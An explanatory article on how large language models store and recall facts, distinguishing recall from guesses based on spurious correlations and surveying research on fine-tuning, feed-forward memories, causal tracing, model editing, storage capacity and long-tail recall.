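# Factual knowledge and spurious correlations in large language models

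## What does it mean for a language model to know a fact?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to look up facts, such as where a band first played or where a chemist was born. A model with web search can find the answer in a document. Without search or a document in the prompt, it has to rely on what it learned in training. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, and they call a question asked under these conditions a closed-book question.

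Some of a language model's closed-book answers are facts stated in its training text. Others are guesses based on patterns that usually hold, and many of these guesses are right. A reader cannot tell from the answer alone which kind it is.

### How text prediction leaves facts in a model

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units with a numerical weight on every connection between them. These weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. They start out random, as the Harvard computer scientist Stratos Idreos explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), and data then passes through the network.

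Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how a language model is trained. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. A loss function scores the prediction against the actual next token, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. This repeats over millions or billions of examples.

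Suppose the training text includes the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club". English grammar allows thousands of continuations after "at the", so a network that has learned little besides grammar might give "Boardwalk" a probability of 1 in 1,000. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 6.9. If the weights come to link Oasis and a first gig with the Boardwalk, and the probability rises to 1 in 2, the loss drops to about 0.7. The fact ends up in the weights without anyone entering it, because weights that contain it predict the text better.

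The same training also reinforces anything else that improves the model's predictions. A rule of thumb that usually predicts the right token lowers the loss, even if it has nothing to do with why that token is right.

In this first stage, pretraining, developers train the model on text and code, often trillions of words. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on example prompts with good responses, then on human rankings of its answers, so that it behaves like an assistant. Post-training can also teach a model to reason at length before answering, or to decline a question.

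### One fact, four abilities

Researchers commonly represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, used the triple (Dante, born-in, Florence). For their LAMA probe, they counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the blank in a sentence like "Dante was born in ___". In the Oasis example, the subject is Oasis, the relation is "played their first gig at", and the object is the Boardwalk, a Manchester club.

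The example comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a single score for right and wrong answers conflates at least four abilities.

| Ability | What the model receives | What it has to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducing the sentence | A passage about the band that breaks off after "their first gig at the" | Boardwalk |
| Answering a question | "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" | The Boardwalk |
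| Answering the reverse question | "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk in Manchester?" | Oasis |
| Recognising the answer | Either question, with four options | A choice among the four |

A language model can most easily produce a fact when the prompt looks like the training text that stated it. Completing that text correctly is evidence that the model has encoded the fact, meaning that the fact is present in its weights. Recall is producing the fact in answer to an ordinary question, without the surrounding passage. A model can encode a fact without being able to recall it, much as a person may be able to finish a line of a song but not quote it on request.

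A database row can be used to look up either the band or the venue, but a language model that answers the direct question may fail the reverse one. Training on the sentence above rewards the model for predicting "Boardwalk" after "Oasis", but not "Oasis" after "Boardwalk". The reverse question also needs to name the city, because The Clash played their first gig at a pub in Sheffield that was later called the Boardwalk. Recognizing the right answer is easier than producing it, because the answer is already listed and a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Calderon and colleagues found that most models have more trouble producing answers to reverse questions than to direct ones, but no more trouble picking them from a list. So a model's failure to produce "Oasis" does not show that it lacks the link between the band and the club.

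Which of the four counts as knowing depends partly on the definition, and the definitions in use differ a lot. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a model as having mastered a piece of knowledge if it answers the corresponding question correctly. Calderon and colleagues also require correct answers across different wordings and in both directions.

Philosophers have tended to require that the answer be right for a suitable reason. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares five philosophical definitions of knowledge and works out what each would require of a language model. One defines knowledge as true belief, where a belief has to fit with everything that follows from it. Another adds justification. Both exclude lucky guesses, the first because a guess is not a belief and the second because nothing justifies a guess. In the same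 researchers' 2024 survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, 11% of the philosophers agreed that the language models of the time knew things, compared with 34% of the computer scientists. Part of that gap reflects different preferences among the definitions, so it is little evidence of what the models could do. Because models guess well, the useful part of these definitions for assessing factual answers is that they exclude guesses.

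### When a pattern stands in for a fact

Many people whose surnames end in "-kov" come from Russia. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern as its example of a spurious correlation, a regularity in the training data that often points to the right answer but is not what makes it right. Family history explains the surname and, usually, the birthplace, but the surname does not cause the birthplace.

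The correlation between surname and birthplace is real, and it is good evidence about a group. For example, it helps in estimating how many of a thousand people called Volkov were born in Russia. But it can give the wrong answer about one person. If an imaginary Ivan Volkov was born in Lisbon, "Russia" is a sensible guess for someone who knows only his name, but it is false as a statement of where he was born. When a model presents a false statement of this sort as fact, researchers call it a hallucination.

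Wang and colleagues invented people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and they controlled how strongly a surname predicted these attributes. With probability ρ, a person gets the value associated with their surname; otherwise, they get one chosen uniformly at random from all K possible values. A guess from the surname alone is right with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/K, which is 0.901 for ρ = 0.9 and 100 cities. A model could therefore answer about nine in ten questions correctly without having learned any facts about individuals, and all its errors would be about people who don't fit the pattern.

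A model can make such guesses from co-occurrence as well as from names. Co-occurrence is how often two words or entities appear in the same text. Oasis and Manchester appear together constantly, so a model asked for the city of the band's first gig could correctly answer "Manchester" on that basis alone. This kind of guessing is less reliable when the question is more specific. If asked for the venue, the model might wrongly answer the Haçienda, a Manchester club more famous than the actual venue.

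Surface cues are features of the question, such as the order of the options or the fame of an entity. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Mount Everest, which is famous because it is the tallest mountain. A model that always picks the more famous of two mountains will therefore seem to know their heights.

### What one right answer leaves open

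A language model can give the same correct answer by recalling a fact or by guessing. Millière and Buckner treat this as a case of the distinction between performance and competence. A system can do well on a test by exploiting regularities that happen to correlate with the correct answers, and its score is then weak evidence of the ability the test was supposed to measure. The problem is older than language models. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a network that did well at classifying photographs of skin lesions when they were like those it had trained on. Photographs of malignant lesions in its training set more often had a ruler in them, and the network had learned to treat rulers as a sign of malignancy.

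Repeating a question does little to show whether a model recalled a fact or guessed from a pattern, since a strong pattern produces the same answer every time. Researchers have to change something that would affect a guess and a recalled fact differently.

The easiest change to make is to reword the prompt. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but answers Hamburg when given a longer sentence with the same meaning. An answer that changes in this way depends on the phrasing. But every paraphrase of a question about Ivan Volkov's birthplace contains the name Volkov, so rewording won't expose a guess based on the surname.

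Reversing the question is a better way to rule out guesses based on correlations. A surname suggests a country, but many people share a country, so most guesses that work in the original direction fail in reverse. Guessing is easier in a multiple-choice list, where one name ending in "-kov" may stand out. It is also easier when the answer is Oasis, a reasonable guess for almost any question about a famous band and a Manchester club of the 1990s. Models can fail reverse questions about facts they do encode, so a wrong answer is only weak evidence that a model doesn't know the fact.

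Cases that run against the pattern are a more direct test. If a model correctly places Ivan Volkov in Lisbon, the surname cannot have produced that answer. Lehmann and colleagues build test sets on this principle, choosing pairs in which the more famous entity is the correct answer half the time. A model that picks by fame then scores 50%, no better than chance. It could still use any cue that the researchers did not think to balance.

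Controlled training data removes most of the remaining doubt about whether a model is recalling a fact or guessing. Wang and colleagues wrote the biographies themselves, so they know what the model was trained on. They invented 20,000 people and kept half of them out of pretraining, so a correct answer about anyone in that half has to be a guess. But the models in these experiments are mostly small and trained on invented lives, so separate evidence is needed to tell whether commercial models behave the same way.

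### Structured knowledge or statistical patterns

A wider disagreement about what language models learn underlies these tests. Lehmann and colleagues call one side the world-model view, which holds that models internalise structured knowledge of the world and can use it. They call the other the statistical-parrot view, which holds that surface patterns largely drive the output.

Mitchell reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that text is a projection of the world, and that a network trained to predict text accurately learns a compressed and usable representation of that world. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the philosophers and scientists Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they respond to the objections that models are parrots and that they lack world models.

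On the other side, the linguist Emily Bender separates the form of language from its meaning, and uses that distinction in *ChatGP-why* (Bender, 2023) to explain why language models do not "understand". According to Mitchell, the computer scientists Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun credit the models' success to approximate retrieval from an enormous memorised store. In a 2022 survey, language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

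The most cited evidence for world models comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* gives its rate of illegal moves as 0.01%, compared with 93.29% before training. Researchers later recovered the board position from the network's internal activity, and showed that altering this activity changed the predicted moves to fit the altered board. This is hard to explain as pure parroting. But further studies, summarised by Millière and Buckner, found a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than a single consistent procedure. Mitchell (2025) concluded in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM* that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models was still lacking. Othello is also a closed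 game with fixed rules, which makes it very different from subjects such as the biographies of musicians.

The two camps are closer on single facts than their slogans suggest. Both can accept that a model has a store of memorised facts, and recalling that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk requires only one entry in it. They disagree about whether the entries connect. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses do. Each answer could reasonably appear in a text about animals (the second holds for nearly all mammals), but taken literally the three cannot all be true.

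## How does a model learn a fact, store it and read it out?

Whether a model can recall a fact it has encoded depends heavily on how the training text presented that fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had one sentence for each of six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They pretrained small models on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) on questions and answers about half the people. They tested the models with questions about the other half, who had appeared only in the pretraining biographies.

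### Why one wording is not enough

When each person had a single biography, the models predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy during pretraining but then answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A larger model and 1,350 passes over the data did not help. The best result was 33%, for birth dates, which always came right after the name.

Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies, with different wordings and shuffled sentences. Five wordings with the sentences in a fixed order gave 41%, and five shuffles of the same six sentences gave 70%.

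Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the reason with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity to detect what information it contains. In the models trained on single biographies, a probe could identify a person's employer almost 100% of the time at the word just before the employer's name, but only about 2% of the time at earlier words. The model was predicting the employer from everything that came before it in the biography, roughly as "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works at Meta". A question gives only the person's name, so most of those details are missing. In the models trained on varied and shuffled biographies, a probe could identify all six attributes before the text had stated any of them.

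This is a spurious correlation. A birth date, a university and a major together identify a single person in the training text, so when the attributes always appear in the same order, these three predict the employer almost perfectly, even though they do not determine it. Shuffling the order makes the earlier attributes unreliable and leaves the name as the only reliable cue.

Varied biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about others. The researchers added a second group of 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original group, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from books and Wikipedia did not have this effect. A model can therefore answer questions about a fact mentioned only once in its training data, provided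 it has learned from similar texts to attach such facts to names.

### Statistics first, individuals later

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used similar biographies to follow the learning step by step and found three phases. In the first, very short phase, the model learns how common each birthplace or employer is in the whole population, and by the end it predicts as well as is possible without knowledge of individuals. In the second phase, its performance stays flat for a long time. It begins to connect particular people with their own attributes only in the third phase. The second phase lengthens almost in proportion to the number of people.

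The model's attention patterns change during the flat phase. Attention is the mechanism that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, uses to move information from one token's position to another's. Zucchet and colleagues saved a model's attention patterns at different points in its training, then trained new models from scratch with those patterns imposed on them. The new models skipped the flat phase altogether when the patterns came from after it. The researchers suggest that training on a wrong prediction can correct what the model stores about a name only once attention connects the answer to that name, and that until then the correction spreads over irrelevant words.

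The order of these phases matters for telling recall from guessing. A model learns the population's statistics before it learns facts about any individual, so it can make statistical guesses about people it has not yet learned about. But as soon as the models began to learn facts about individuals, they also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who were not in the training data. They were less confident about these people than about those in the training data, but much more confident than the statistics justified.

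### Adding facts after pretraining

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning as a way to add facts that pretraining missed. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They asked it each question many times with different example prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

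The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and the more of them it learned, the worse it did on test questions about other facts. A straight-line fit described the relationship well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples known and learned) − 8.3 × (share of examples unknown and learned)

This gives about 44% for a model that has learned a training set of only known facts, and about 29% if the set contains only unknown facts. A model fine-tuned on unknown facts alone still got 95.6% of the facts it had known best right when training stopped early, but only 55.8% when training ran to completion.

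The damage has at least three possible explanations. Training on unknown facts might teach a model to answer whether or not it knows. New facts might use up limited space. Or they might overwrite old facts that resemble them. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in newer open models, then used invented places to separate these explanations. Some had plausible names, such as Bergadena, made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned the facts about both kinds completely. Learning a million facts about places with plausible names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while learning a million about places with random codes lowered it by at most 4. Mixtures of name and code caused drops in between, which were larger when the model's internal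 representations of them were closer to those of real cities.

This is good evidence for overwriting, at least in small models. Most of the damage can be avoided. In the main experiment, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by about 15 points. When Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for departing from its earlier output probabilities, accuracy fell by only about 2 points and the model still learned the new facts. Some of the damage may be to recall rather than to the stored facts.

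### Feed-forward layers as memories

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to this vector. The feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) then processes each token's vector separately and adds the result to it. In the usual design, feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the stack's parameters.

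Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that this component works like a lookup table with soft matching. Leaving out constant terms, its formula is:

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … , where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

- **x** is the token's vector, with d numbers.
- **K** is a matrix of learned weights. Each row kᵢ is a key, also with d numbers. (Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped.)
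- **f** is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.
- **mᵢ** is the memory coefficient, which is large when x closely matches key kᵢ.
- **V** is a second matrix of the same size as K. Its row vᵢ is the value that belongs to key kᵢ.

The output is a sum of values, each weighted by how well its key matched. If "Oasis" in the context of a first gig strongly matches a key, that key's value can push the model towards "Boardwalk".

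The researchers examined 160 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, graduate students read the 25 text fragments that activated it most and found at least one recognisable pattern every time. In the lower layers the pattern was often a shared last word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the top layers, a value's highest-ranked token matched the word that followed its key's strongest example at most 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

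A typical input activated hundreds of keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value in it. Rows therefore don't correspond one-to-one with facts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same formula and presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of it.

Stronger evidence that facts go into the feed-forward layers comes from restricting which weights training can change. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned only a model's attention weights, it learned 1% of the new facts. When they fine-tuned only the feed-forward weights, it learned 94%, about as many as when they fine-tuned all the weights. They added these facts to a small model after pretraining, and pretraining itself may distribute facts more widely.

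### From the subject to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, process prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" when they answer correctly (here, "Apple"). They described three stages.

The first is enrichment of the subject. At the last token of "Beats Music", the early feed-forward layers add a lot of information related to the subject, before the model selects the relevant piece. When the researchers switched off ten early feed-forward layers at this position in GPT-2, the share of subject-related words among the top 50 read from the vector fell by about 88%. Switching off attention there reduced the share by less than 30%.

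Next, attention carries information from the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt, where the model will produce its answer. In the third stage, extraction, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to pull the matching attribute out of the enriched subject. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

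In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update had the final answer as its top word. Before that step, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention did much more than copy the vector's top word. In about 30% of these extractions, the weights of some attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer) already linked the subject to the answer, so attention may store part of a fact as well as transport it.

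The enriched subject contains more than facts about the subject. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top words in GPT-2 included Indonesia and Jakarta, but also Thailand and Bangkok. The measure of enrichment counts a word as related if it appears in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, so it can't separate facts about Sukarno from words that merely co-occur with his name.

### Causal tracing

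Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a more direct way to find the states that matter, called causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt it completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and save all its internal states.
2. Run it again after adding random noise to the vectors for "Beats Music". The probability of "Apple" drops.
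3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer.
4. Measure how much of the probability returns.

Suppose the probability of "Apple" is 60% in the clean run, 5% in the noisy run and 35% with one state restored. That state then has an indirect effect of 30 percentage points. Researchers average this effect over many prompts and map the results by token and layer. In GPT models, the average effect is large in early and middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject, which fits the enrichment stage well.

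Later work has partly confirmed this account. Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated the tracing on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). The earlier findings held for GPT and most Llama models. In Alibaba's Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention states also had a large effect.

Their follow-up tests gave conflicting results. In one Qwen model, corrupting the most important feed-forward layer removed 84% of the recovered probability, but corrupting the most important attention layer removed only 8%. A second test, which zeroed out each component's output, again implicated early attention. Choe and colleagues trust the second test more, because information blocked in one attention layer can take another route. They conclude that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention. However, early attention also combines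 the tokens of a name, such as "Beats" and "Music", into one representation, and breaking that step would prevent recall wherever the fact was stored.

The late stage looks more consistent across models. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that stated a false capital and then asked for the capital. They translated the vector at each layer into word probabilities to see where the model began to favour the memorised capital or the one in the prompt. In every model family tested, the probabilities of the two capitals separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

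### What editing shows about storage

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, changing the weights there should change what the model recalls. Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on this idea. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, a network that is not a transformer, and gives the example of making a model say that Emmanuel Macron is the president of England rather than France.

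ROME treats a weight matrix W in a feed-forward layer as a memory that turns a key into a value. For the Macron prompt, the layer receives a key k\*, and the editor works out a value v\* that would make the model answer "England". ROME then adds a small matrix Δ so that (W + Δ)k\* ≈ v\*. The simplest Δ that achieves this is:

Δ = (v\* − Wk\*) k\*ᵀ / (k\* · k\*)

For any other key k, this edit shifts the output by (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\* · k) / (k\* · k\*). The shift is zero if k is orthogonal to k\* and grows as the two become more alike. ROME uses a refined version that changes the outputs for other keys less, but the formula shows why an edit can also change neighbouring facts. Kaplan and colleagues derived the same dependence on similarity for fine-tuning, which is why learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make a model place Milan there too.

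Edits made with cruder methods can affect many neighbouring facts. When Meng and colleagues used plain fine-tuning to change facts in GPT-J, every targeted fact changed, but the model then got nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong. ROME was much better at changing a fact across different wordings while leaving neighbouring subjects alone. Its edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, which tracing had also pointed to. The researchers took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

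Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) challenged that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They showed, as Geva and colleagues report, that editing weights outside the location tracing identifies can change a fact, so tracing is a poor guide to where editing will work. The objection seems right. A successful edit shows that a change at that point can override the answer, and because every layer adds to the same vector, changes at many points can do that. Tracing has a similar limit, because a restored state includes everything that earlier layers computed.

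Editing methods still depend on the tracing results. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) lists ROME and three later methods that rely on them, and checks the assumption by tracing a two-layer toy model, where the first feed-forward layer again scored higher than the second. That makes the first layer a reasonable place to edit, but it doesn't settle where the fact is stored. The side effects of editing are better evidence about storage, and they suggest that facts about similar subjects share weights, so changing one fact can change others.

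### Associations and facts in one sum

The network also stores plain word associations alongside facts. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) fine-tuned models on two kinds of text about invented facts, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". The first kind stated each fact in ten wordings. The second only implied it, by giving each of several cities a colour and then stating that Andoria's capital had Copperton's colour. In the second kind, Copperton appeared with Andoria no more often than the other cities did.

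Both kinds of text taught Llama 3 8B to answer the direct questions perfectly. But on multiple-choice questions, the model trained on direct statements scored only 58%, while the model trained on indirect text scored 99%. On questions that combined two facts, they scored 39% and 93%. Models trained on direct statements had learned little more than that the words go together, since they gave "Copperton" about the same probability whether the prompt said that the capital "is" or "is not".

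The researchers then reset the fine-tuned weights layer by layer. Direct answers learned from plain statements depended mostly on the middle layers, while knowledge that models could use in other tasks depended on the lowest third. The experiment covered only 20 pairs of facts, so it doesn't establish how pretraining divides these roles among the layers. But it shows that a model can answer a direct question correctly from co-occurrence alone, even when the fact was stated in training.

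A model could use both sources for the same answer. Bilal Chughtai, Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda proposed in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) that a model recalls a fact by adding up separate signals, each of which may be too weak to produce the answer alone. This fits the design of transformers, in which every attention and feed-forward component adds its output to a running total. The model then converts the final total into a score for each possible next token.

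In an invented example, the prompt is "Oasis played their first gig at the". One signal makes words connected with Oasis more likely, including their song "Wonderwall", and the other does the same for music venues.

| Signal | Boardwalk | Haçienda | Wonderwall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connected with Oasis | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Is a music venue | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |

The Boardwalk ranks first only when the two signals are added together. If these are the only three options, the standard conversion from scores to probabilities gives it about 51%, against 31% for the Haçienda. Neither signal has to contain the complete fact, and either could come partly from co-occurrence. If the link between Oasis and the Boardwalk had a score of 1 instead of 2, the Haçienda would win by 3.5 to 3, and the same process would produce a wrong answer.

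## How does recall vary with model size, model type and the frequency of the fact?

Larger models recall more facts than smaller ones, and nearly all models recall common facts better than rare ones. Limited capacity explains much of both patterns, because a model has a fixed number of weights, which must encode grammar, code, arithmetic and a lot of text that users are unlikely to ask about, as well as facts.

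### How much one parameter can hold

Researchers measure this space in bits. Picking one of K equally likely values takes log₂ K bits, so a coin toss takes 1 bit and a choice among 100 cities takes about 6.6. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a founding year, which takes about 9 bits if it could be any of about 500 years. (This Li is Bojie Li of the start-up Pine AI, not Allen-Zhu's co-author.)

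In 2024 Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many such bits a model can store. They used the same kind of invented biographies as in their earlier work, for up to 20 million people. Each person's details, apart from the name, come to about 48 bits. They trained models of many sizes on different numbers of people, then used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum information it must have stored. The limit was about 2 bits per parameter. Models without feed-forward layers had much the same limit, so attention weights can store facts in such models.

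At that rate, a model with a billion parameters holds 2 billion bits, enough for at most some 220 million founding years.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small GPT-style models on random tokens, which a model can predict better than chance only by memorising them. If each token is one of 1,024 equally likely ones, it carries 10 bits of information. When the trained model gives the right token a probability of 1/2, only 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the model has memorised the other 9. The researchers added up the memorised bits for larger and larger datasets until the total stopped growing. Storing each parameter with 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

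Morris and colleagues count anything in the weights that makes an exact string easier to predict. Allen-Zhu and Li count facts about people, mostly stated in many wordings, that a model can use to answer questions, so their figure of 2 bits is the better guide to factual recall.

### Patterns take up less space than facts

In the invented biographies, a person's work city takes no extra space to store, because the employer determines it. A pattern that only usually holds also saves space. In the earlier example, surnames predict birth cities with ρ = 0.9, and there are 100 cities. Without the pattern, each person's birth city takes 6.6 bits. With it, the expected city has a probability of 0.901 and each of the other 99 has a probability of 0.001, so the average falls to about 1.1 bits per person, most of which is used for the minority whose birth city isn't the one their surname predicts.

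A model with limited capacity can therefore predict most birth cities from a few shared rules, and it saves the most space by leaving out the exceptions. Morris and colleagues saw a broadly similar shift in models trained on real text. The models memorised individual samples until their capacity was full. When trained on more data than they could memorise, they retained less about particular samples and learned more reusable patterns.

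### Why real models hold far fewer facts

The limit of 2 bits per parameter applies when each fact appears about 1,000 times in training, in any wording. With 100 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 1 bit per parameter, which lowers the number of founding years the model could store from 220 million to 110 million.

Useless text reduces capacity more. When the training data contained seven tokens of junk for every useful token, and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. That would leave room for about 5.5 million founding years. The loss shrank to a factor of 3 with 300 exposures and 1.3 with 1,000. Adding a special token to the start of every useful passage, much like the name of a source website, cut the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to 2-fold. The models learned to prioritize storing text with this token without further help.

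Developers often compress a finished model to make it cheaper to run. In these experiments, reducing each parameter to 8 binary digits did not lower capacity, but reducing it to 4 lowered capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. The founding-year calculation also leaves out the capacity needed to store which institution each year belongs to, and real models need much of their capacity for things other than facts. So 220 million is an upper limit, and any real model of this size should fall well below it.

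### The long tail

Early evidence on frequency came from text that models repeat word for word. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduced more of their training text when they were larger, when a passage occurred more often in the data, and when the prompt contained more of the passage. Each relationship was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, though the results were less consistent across model families.

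Two studies from 2023 extended this to facts. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied the many facts that appear only rarely in training text. They found that accuracy on a question correlated strongly with the number of training documents containing the relevant entity, according to Smith, Shock and colleagues in *Predictable Confabulations* (2026). In BLOOM, a family of open models, accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, with an R² of 0.98 according to Li. (R² is the share of the variation that a fitted line or curve accounts for.) Alex Mallen and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found that the knowledge stored in a model's parameters was reliable only for popular entities, and that looking up documents helped with the rest.

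The tail of rare concepts is long because frequency falls steeply with rank. Smith and colleagues estimated from the number of publications on 65,026 scholarly concepts that a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank raised to the power 1.23. By that rule, the thousandth most common concept appears about 4,900 times less often than the most common one.

An entity's fame is only a rough guide to how often a particular fact about it appears. A famous bridge appears in thousands of texts, but few of them mention when it opened. Li compared questions about the names of museums, bridges, towns and similar entities with questions about their founding years. For obscure entities, models got 30% of the names and 26% of the years right on average. For prominent ones, they got 73% of the names but only 47% of the years.

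Recall also varies with the kind of entity. Models did better on the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence would predict, and much worse on those of towns. Li suggests this is because bibliographies contain many journal names and dates, while a town's founding date tends to appear in one section of its Wikipedia page. A person's name can also make recognition less likely. At similar citation counts, the recognition rate was 23% for computer scientists with short or common East Asian names and 45% for those with distinctive names.

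### Size and coverage in one formula

Smith and colleagues studied the two effects together by asking 38 models, counting variants of the same model separately, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The researchers used the number of works as a proxy for how much training text covers a topic, because they could not see the training data.

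An automated service, SourceVerify, scored each reference by comparing it with public catalogues. The title and identifier have a weight of 0.25 each, the authors 0.20, and the year and venue 0.15 each. The service adds a field's weight if it matches the catalogue and subtracts it if it contradicts the catalogue, then divides the total by the combined weight of the fields present in the reference. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and year, the wrong journal and no identifier scores (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.6. Another language model judged whether the reference was relevant, and the researchers multiplied the two scores to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

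One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four validated it. Its ratings matched those of human reviewers 94% of the time. All its errors were real references that it could not confirm, so it never passed a fake reference as real.

For the 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the best fit was:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

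Here P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ draws an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that is flat near 0, steep in the middle and flat again near 1. The formula gives these predictions:

| Parameters | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1,000,000 works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.81 |

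An 8-billion-parameter model should recall facts on a topic with a million works about as well as a 70-billion-parameter model does on a topic with a thousand works.

The fit had an R² of 0.60 over all 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone accounted for 42% of the variation and topic coverage for another 18%. Within single model families, straight-line fits had R² values of 0.74 to 0.94, but each family had only three to six models, and a line can fit three points closely fairly easily.

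In the straight-line fits, quality rose by about 0.22 for every tenfold increase in model size within Meta's Llama family, and by about 0.08 for every tenfold increase in topic coverage across families. A tenfold increase in Llama model size therefore corresponds to about the same gain as a 600-fold increase in publications on the topic at a fixed model size, roughly the difference in coverage between mini-grid electrification and renewable energy. The sigmoid fit, which estimates both effects together, gives a factor of about 1,600.

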